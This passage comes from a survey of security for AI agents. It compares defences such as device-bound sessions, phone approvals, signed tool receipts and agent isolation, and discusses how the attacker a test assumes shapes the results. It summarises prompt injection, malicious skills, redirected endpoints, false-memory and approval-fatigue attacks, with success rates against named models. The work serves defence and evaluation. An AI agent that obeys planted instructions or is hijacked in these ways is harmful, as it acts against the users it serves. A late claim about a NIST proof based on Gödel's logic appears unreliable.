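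Kodathala and colleagues also found that the phone added no measurable benefit over a trusted card on the agent's own computer. This is compatible with Breckenridge and colleagues' proof because the experiments assumed that the card on the computer remained trustworthy. Kodathala and colleagues note that the card loses its independence if the computer is compromised. Their result therefore suggests that a well-designed card on the computer is enough against a misled agent, but it doesn't support relying on one against same-user malware.

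Two problems remain even with a trustworthy phone. First, an agent or malware can send requests until the user gives in. This worked 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated tired approver, even though the gateway limited the number of requests and locked the agent out after three refusals. Second, the phone never prompts the user to approve actions that their policy already permits.

Both research teams assume the phone itself is not compromised. A passkey also signs a value it doesn't display, so the user depends on the approval page to show the right action. If the same attacker controls that page, the signature may be for an action the user never saw.

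### What a signature on a result proves

An agent also depends on the information its tools return. In ToolJack, an attacker supplied false web pages to Claude, which had no way to check where they came from. Signatures can address part of this problem.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the agent's runtime signs a receipt for every tool call. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a search that never took place.

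The receipt proves less about the result itself. If the key is secret and the signature is valid, someone with the key signed that exact content, but the content may still be false. A mail server could correctly sign a message in which a stranger claims to be the user's bank, and a browser could correctly sign the text of a dishonest web page. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) distinguishes authenticity from truth by giving verified tool calls a signature but providing no way to sign untrusted tool content or the model's own prose as verified information.

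In ToolJack, the attacker had stolen only a token, so a signature from the user's real browser extension could have exposed the attacker's fake extension. But malware that stayed on the computer might have been able to alter the page before the real extension signed it, or to use that extension's key. The tool receipts use the same secret key to create and check each signature, so malware that could read the runtime's memory could probably forge them.

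If the model provider signed each action, the client could reject any substituted by a dishonest router or redirected endpoint. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) notes that providers don't currently attach such signatures. The client would also need to get the provider's public key from somewhere a repository can't change, or an attacker could replace the key along with the endpoint address.

The signature would show that the provider's model produced the action, even if a malicious web page had caused the model to produce it. Malware that can change the client could also remove the signature check.

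### Isolating the agent

Most of these problems arise because the agent and the user's other programs share an account. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating them in the operating system. Before starting a task, the agent declares what it needs, such as certain documents, one website and permission to send a message. The system then builds an isolated environment that contains only those functions. If the agent didn't declare network access, its environment has no means of connecting.

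A separate gateway holds all passwords, keys and cookies. To fetch a document or send a message, the agent sends a request to the gateway, which uses the login without revealing it. Another component checks each request against the declaration and records the request. A small kernel keeps the environments apart.

Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who has taken over the agent completely and can run code in its environment. This attacker still couldn't copy a login or open undeclared files, but might combine permitted functions harmfully, for example by reading a confidential table, summarising it and sending the summary to an approved address. To prevent this, the system would have to track the data from one step to the next. The researchers also accept that an attacker could leak small amounts of information through the timing or length of permitted messages.

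This design mainly protects the computer from the agent, but on an infected laptop the agent needs protection from malware. Isolation can do both if the user's ordinary programs also run outside the agent's environment and can't reach the gateway. Malware in the user's account then couldn't read the agent's logins or edit its memory.

The malware could still change any document that the user shares with the agent, which would give it roughly the powers of a content attacker. If the user types requests in an ordinary window, the malware could also type requests of its own. The declarations and approvals need protection for the same reason, and Zhao and colleagues assume that both come from a trusted source.

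AgenticOS is a concept, and Zhao and colleagues report no tests of a working version. It also assumes a trustworthy kernel, so it wouldn't protect against an attacker who controls the kernel. Each request would pass through several layers, making it slower than an ordinary system call, and existing software would need changes to run in the agent's environment. Ganesan suggests isolating agents on today's computers with lightweight virtual machines, which would probably require fewer changes.

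### Comparing the defences

The table covers the main harm that each capability lets an attacker do through the agent. Its entries apply only if each defence works as designed and the services involved support it. "Limited" means the attacker can still do some of the harm, or can do it only for a short time.

| Attacker's capability and the harm | DBSC | Agent Authenticator | Approval on a second device | Signed replies and results | Isolation |
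|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply content: mislead the agent into acting | Unaffected | Limited | Limited | Unaffected | Limited |
| Change the endpoint: receive the login and answer as the model | Unaffected | Limited | Limited | Limited | Prevented |
| Control a browser component: give the agent orders as the user | Unaffected | Limited | Limited | Unaffected | Limited |
| Read files and memory: use the agent's logins elsewhere | Limited | Prevented | Limited | Unaffected | Prevented |
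| Change files and memory: direct the agent from the device | Unaffected | Limited | Limited | Unaffected | Limited |
| Act as administrator: do the same without the system's barriers | Unaffected | Limited | Limited | Unaffected | Unaffected |

These ratings are judgements based on the designs, and only some have experimental support. Isolation prevents harm from a changed endpoint only if the attacker can't also change the agent's declaration, and it protects logins only if malware can't reach the gateway. Ganesan excludes attackers with administrator access, but the Agent Authenticator is rated "limited" against them because the service would still refuse actions that fall outside the mandate or lack a required approval from the user's phone.

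None of the defences fully prevents harm from malware that stays on the device. Several can restrict what it does, and DBSC can end its access to a browser session once someone has removed the malware.

The costs also differ:

| Defence | Hardware | Server changes | User effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBSC | A security chip or equivalent | Registration and refresh addresses on every participating website | None |
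| Agent Authenticator | A security chip for AL2, specialised cloud hardware for AL3 | Services must check keys, mandates and approvals | Signing mandates and approving risky actions |
| Approval on a second device | A phone or suitable hardware wallet | Services or a gateway must check approvals | Reading and answering each request |
| Signed replies and results | No special hardware for basic signatures | Providers and tools must sign, and clients must check | None |
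| Isolation | Reliable hardware isolation | A gateway for logins and outside services | Approving declarations and high-risk actions |

DBSC is the easiest to justify when theft rates are unknown, because users don't have to do anything. Report URI took just under four months to go from its first code to using DBSC for every login, and has published that code for other websites. Approvals take negligible computing time. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway processed a request in about 3.5 milliseconds, not counting network delays. People will spend far longer reading requests, and may stop reading them if there are too many.

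## How the assumed attacker changes a security test

How well a defence works depends on the attacker. Device-bound sessions, for example, make a stolen cookie much less useful to an infostealer but don't stop a web page from misleading the agent. Most tests cover only a few attackers, so anyone using the results needs to know what they imply about attackers that weren't tested.

### What a result implies about other attackers

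Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that a more powerful attacker "can always mimic a weaker one", since nothing forces them to use their extra capabilities. Suppose R(X) means that a system stops attacker X from reaching a particular goal. If A is stronger than B, then

R(A) ⇒ R(B)

If attacker A can do everything attacker B can, a product that withstands A also withstands B, but failing against A doesn't show whether it would withstand B. For example, an agent may lose its login to any malware on the laptop and still be very good at ignoring malicious web pages.

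An evaluator can decide which tests to run by comparing the attackers' capabilities. A repository contributor, a malicious browser extension and an infostealer each have a capability that the other two lack, so a product needs a separate test against each. But a product that withstands the contributor doesn't need another test against someone who has the same goal and can only write web pages.

An attacker who controls more of a system should succeed at least as often as one who controls less, provided the goal and the system stay the same. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Attacks using a malicious skill, a set of instructions that teaches an agent a task, succeeded 83.3% of the time against Google's agent framework running Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks that combined a skill with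 a malicious tool succeeded only 64.1% of the time, probably because the two groups of attacks had different tasks and goals.

"The system" also includes the software around the model. When an outsider planted the instructions, attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's agent framework and 35.6% in OpenClaw.

If the goal and system are the same but the stronger attacker does worse, the testers have probably missed the best attack. Gilmer and colleagues call this result a "hardness inversion". They found it in research on image classifiers, where some papers reported better protection against attackers who knew a model's internals than against attackers who didn't. Other researchers later showed that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their developers had reported.

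Testers can also underestimate an attacker by not trying hard enough. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, gives an example. CAISI staff tested agents running an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing prompt injection succeeded 11% of the time. A red team then wrote attacks for this particular model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team hadn't used to develop it. In both tests the attacker could only supply content, but the red team had studied the target.

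Repeating an attack also helps the attacker. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some of the attacks must fail nearly every time.

### Passing too easily and failing together

An evaluator who assumes too weak an attacker may pass a product that fails in use. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have passed a test that did not include false memories.

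An evaluator who assumes too strong an attacker may fail every product and learn nothing about which is better. Gilmer and colleagues recommend threat models in which no practical attack or defence always succeeds. Suppose product X protects its login with a key that malware can't copy, and product Y keeps its login in a plaintext file. Both are good at ignoring instructions in web pages. The results might be:

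| Attacker | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a web page | Withstands | Withstands |
| Infostealer that copies files and leaves | Withstands | Fails |
| Malware with administrator rights | Fails | Fails |

Only the infostealer test helps a buyer choose between the two products, because an evaluator would call both safe after running only the first test and both unsafe after running only the last.

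An evaluator who assumes a very strong attacker can still distinguish products by measuring the loss instead of recording a pass or fail. For example, if product X's service enforces a $50 spending cap and product Y's has no cap, an attacker with administrator access breaks into both but can spend much more through Y.

Scoring also matters when the attacker is weak. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest, hosted by CAISI's research partner Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model at least once, so a pass-or-fail score would not have distinguished the models. But the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models weren't always more robust.

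### Unrealistic limits and unlimited attackers

Gilmer and colleagues wrote their critique when dozens of papers were proposing defences against attackers who could change an image only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes and couldn't find a compelling one. In a common example from those papers, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. The attacker could instead knock the sign over, which works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

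They ask researchers to give at least one realistic example for any set of rules they study, and to consider whether the attacker would prefer an easier method. Some research on agents has the same weakness. The plan-injection tests, for example, limited the attacker in a way that fits a break-in at a cloud service better than malware on a laptop.

A harder attack can still matter when an easier one exists. For example, a false memory can remain after someone removes the malware that wrote it. Gilmer and colleagues likewise accept that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer, but they object to treating stealth as a rule that the attacker must obey.

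Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, warns of the opposite mistake, assuming that attackers can do more than they can. A successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but no observation proves that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. People are therefore more likely to discover that they have underestimated attackers than that they have overestimated them. If an evaluator wrongly assumes that outsiders can't redirect an agent's endpoint, one incident will expose the error. But if an evaluator wrongly assumes that thieves have already copied most users' logins, years without an incident won't refute the assumption, because the thieves may be waiting.

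As a result, Herley argues, new information can add security measures but never remove any, and nobody can say which matter most. For example, someone who followed the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts might have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as memorising the first 1,362 decimal places of pi.

Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For measure X and condition c, the claim becomes

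Outcome(X | c) > Outcome(not X | c)

If people with and without the measure fare equally well when c holds, the claim is wrong. Choosing a good condition also makes the claim much easier to test. Suppose one user in a million has a session hijacked each year, and device-bound sessions halve this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, Google would need to follow roughly 50 million people in each group for a year. If Google instead compared only users whose cookies an infostealer had copied, and thieves hijacked half of the unprotected accounts and a quarter of the protected ones, about 60 people in each group would be enough.

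Comparing systems with and without a defence can mislead unless the comparison assumes the failure that the defence is meant for. Herley's example is that passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks. A backup defence may likewise seem useless until the main one fails.

Herley doesn't conclude that unproven measures are worthless, and considers waste less serious when most of the resources are spent only once. This favours device-bound sessions, which website developers set up once, over hourly logins.

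*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the same philosophy of science and proposes revising security claims as counterexamples appear. Check Point's discovery of the API key leak in Claude Code was one such counterexample, and it would have given an evaluator who had excluded repository contributors good reason to include them. Herley's argument suggests that evaluators also need a way to drop an attacker from their tests, which requires them to state what evidence would justify doing so.

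### What recent evaluations grant the attacker

Most broad evaluations of agents give the attacker control over text and little else. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can post comments, buy advertisements or send messages that an agent will read. The attacker can't run code on the user's computer or take over a browser session, and the user doesn't supervise the agent. Under these assumptions, the paper tests four agents for nine kinds of harm, including password theft and posting as the user, and reports attack success rates of 80% to 100%.

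DTap includes two attackers. One is an outsider who plants instructions in emails, web pages, tool descriptions or skills while an honest user gives the agent an ordinary task. The other is a user who asks the agent to do something harmful, sometimes with planted text as well.

The table compares these evaluations with some of the client-side studies discussed earlier:

| Evaluation | What the attacker can do | Client capabilities it leaves untested |
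|---|---|---|
| DTap, outsider | Plant text in outside content, tool descriptions and skills | Changing the endpoint, controlling an extension, reading or editing local files directly |
| DTap, malicious user | Give the agent requests, sometimes with planted text | The same |
| Shapira and colleagues | Plant text or images in web content | Everything except supplying content |
| CAISI's tests and the competition | Plant text in data the agent reads | Everything except supplying content |
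| Pirch and colleagues | Send messages, or supply skills, files and websites | Changing the endpoint, controlling an extension, direct access to local files |
| Lee and colleagues | Take over the process that displays a web page | Changing the endpoint, reading or editing the user's files in general |
| Fu and colleagues | Read and rewrite the model's replies | Controlling an extension, direct access to local files |
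| Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues | Add text to the agent's stored memory or plan | Changing the endpoint, controlling an extension, reading local files |

None of these evaluations covers all six client capabilities. The ones that test the client were run on different products and models, so a buyer can't combine their results into a profile of one agent.

The untested capabilities matter more for some agents than for others. Shapira and colleagues distinguish agents that run as extensions in the user's browser, agents that open a fresh browser on the user's computer, and agents that run in a provider's remote sandbox. Only the first kind let a malicious page switch on a camera that the user had allowed a website to use. An agent in a remote sandbox has no access to the user's files, so malware on the laptop gains less from the agent but might still steal the login to its service.

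DTap's malicious-user test measures whether the agent refuses an openly harmful request, so it doesn't measure whether the client can detect requests forged by an attacker who has taken it over. The agent may carry out a forged request to summarise the user's latest emails, because the request looks ordinary.

The two DTap attackers also produce different rankings:

| Agent and model | Attacks by an outsider that succeeded | Attacks by the user that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
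|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI's framework, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| Google's framework, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust against both attackers, but in their results OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did better against outsiders. GPT-OSS-120B looks fairly resistant to outsiders mainly because it often failed to finish tasks it started, including the attacker's.

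These rates also depend on how the researchers chose the attacks. They developed attacks against an agent running GPT-5.1, kept ones that worked, and used them on the other agents. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. DTap may therefore underestimate the risk for any agent more robust than the GPT-5.1 agent. Developing the attacks still mattered a great deal, because nearly all the agents refused when the researchers simply gave them the malicious goals.

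### NIST's guidance so far

NIST has published useful advice on testing agents against malicious content, but it is still preparing broader guidance on agent security. In a January notice in the Federal Register (2026), it asked the public for examples and recommendations that CAISI might use to develop evaluation methods and guidelines.

Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents, and that Princeton asked for standard ways to test reliability, arguing that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. To be 95% confident that reliability is above q, an evaluator needs about 3/(1 − q) attempts without a failure. That is 3,000 attempts for 99.9% and 300,000 for 99.999%, which is more than everyone in the Gray Swan competition made against all 13 models. Even then, the result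 would apply only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker will look for different ones.

In May, a NIST manager expected to release a cybersecurity framework profile for AI during the summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). NIST was also working with CAISI on overlays, which are sets of security controls for particular kinds of AI system.

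*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), the newest document, is a 9 November draft that classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agents and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary, so evaluators still have to choose which attackers to assume.

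For hijacking tests, CAISI recommends adapting attacks to the target and allowing repeated attempts. It also recommends reporting results separately for each malicious task, because a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email does much less damage than one that runs a malicious program. These practices would be just as useful for testing an agent against an infostealer or a malicious extension.

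### An example with expected losses

An evaluator who wants to compare defences across several attackers can estimate the expected yearly loss

E = Σ p × s × L

where p is the chance that a user faces a particular attack during the year, s is the chance that it succeeds, and L is the loss if it does. The following figures are invented, with losses in hundreds of dollars:

| Attack | p | s | L | Expected loss |
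|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.30 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.15 |
| Redirected endpoint | 0.02 | 0.80 | 40 | 0.64 |
| Malware that reads local files | 0.03 | 0.95 | 60 | 1.71 |
| Total | | | | 2.50 |

The company that makes this agent can afford one improvement. A better filter would halve the success rate of malicious content, saving 0.075, or $7.50 per user per year. Binding tokens to a key on the device would leave a thief with less to use elsewhere. If this reduced the other two losses to 5 and 20, it would save 0.56 + 1.14 = 1.70, or $170 per user per year.

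A test limited to malicious content would favour the filter, because the bound tokens don't affect that attack. A pass-or-fail test with local malware would not show the tokens' benefit either, because the malware still succeeds 95% of the time and the tokens reduce only what it gains.

But the result depends heavily on p. If redirection and local malware were each 100 times rarer, the bound tokens would save only 0.017 and the filter would be the better choice. The two improvements are equally good when these attacks are about 23 times rarer than in the table (1.70 ÷ 0.075). Without infection rates for agent users, a company may not know whether its attack rates are above or below that break-even point, but it can calculate the point and check whether its own incident records make either case more plausible.

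The formula also treats the attacks as independent, but attackers who find bound tokens unprofitable may turn to malicious content. That wouldn't change the choice in this example, because even if every user faced such content each year, the expected loss from it would rise by only 0.35, compared with the 1.70 saved. This shift could matter more if the attackers also became better at writing the content.

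### Reporting a test

A useful report gives a separate result for each attacker, a baseline without the agent, and a reason for each exclusion.

Tests by Pirch and colleagues clearly show why results should be reported separately for each type of attacker. They tried 16 attacks on four agents. Eleven attacks came from someone allowed to message the agent, and five came from a malicious skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

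| Agent | Successful attacks by message, out of 11 | Successful attacks by skill, out of 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| NemoClaw | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Nanobot | 3 | 4 (one not applicable) | 7 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 0 (four not applicable) | 7 |

Nanobot and IronClaw have the same total but suit different users. Nanobot is probably the better choice for someone who shares an agent with colleagues and installs no outside skills. IronClaw withstood the only skill attack that applied to it, but did worse than Nanobot against people who could message it.

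For each result, testers also need to report the number of attempts, the product's version, and whether they adapted their attacks to the product. Without these details, nobody can tell whether 11% or 81% better describes a model like the one CAISI tested. Results become outdated as products and attacks change. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on Gödel's logic, that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems.

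When a test finds a failure, the report should identify the component that allowed it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen et al.) distinguishes where a failure becomes visible from where its cause entered the system. If an agent emails a stranger after receiving a forged request, the model may seem to be misbehaving, but the client that accepted the request needs the fix.

An evaluator needs the baseline to calculate the agent's added harm, and the baseline also limits how much any defence built into the agent can save. If the malware in the invented example could use the browser's cookies to cause a loss of 45 without the agent, binding only the agent's tokens could reduce the loss from 60 to 45 at best, not to 20. The saving on local malware would fall from 1.14 to 0.43, so the company would do better to protect the browser's cookies as well.

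Evaluators can reasonably exclude attacks from a test if they explain why, because readers who disagree then know what to test next. Pirch and colleagues exclude attacks on an agent's web management page because existing research on website security already covers them. They also assume that the initial pairing between an agent and its user is secure, since an impostor at that stage would defeat every later protection.

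A vendor's refusal to repair a flaw isn't a sufficient reason for an independent evaluator to exclude it. Better reasons depend on facts that could change:

| Excluded attacker | Possible reason | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Malware with administrator rights | Every product fails and the losses are about the same | One product limits the loss, for example with a spending cap |
| Same-user malware that stays on the device | The operating system doesn't separate it from the agent | The agent moves into an isolated environment |
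| Repository contributor | The agent never opens shared repositories | The vendor adds programming features |
| Malicious browser extension | The employer blocks all extensions | Employees use the same agent account at home |
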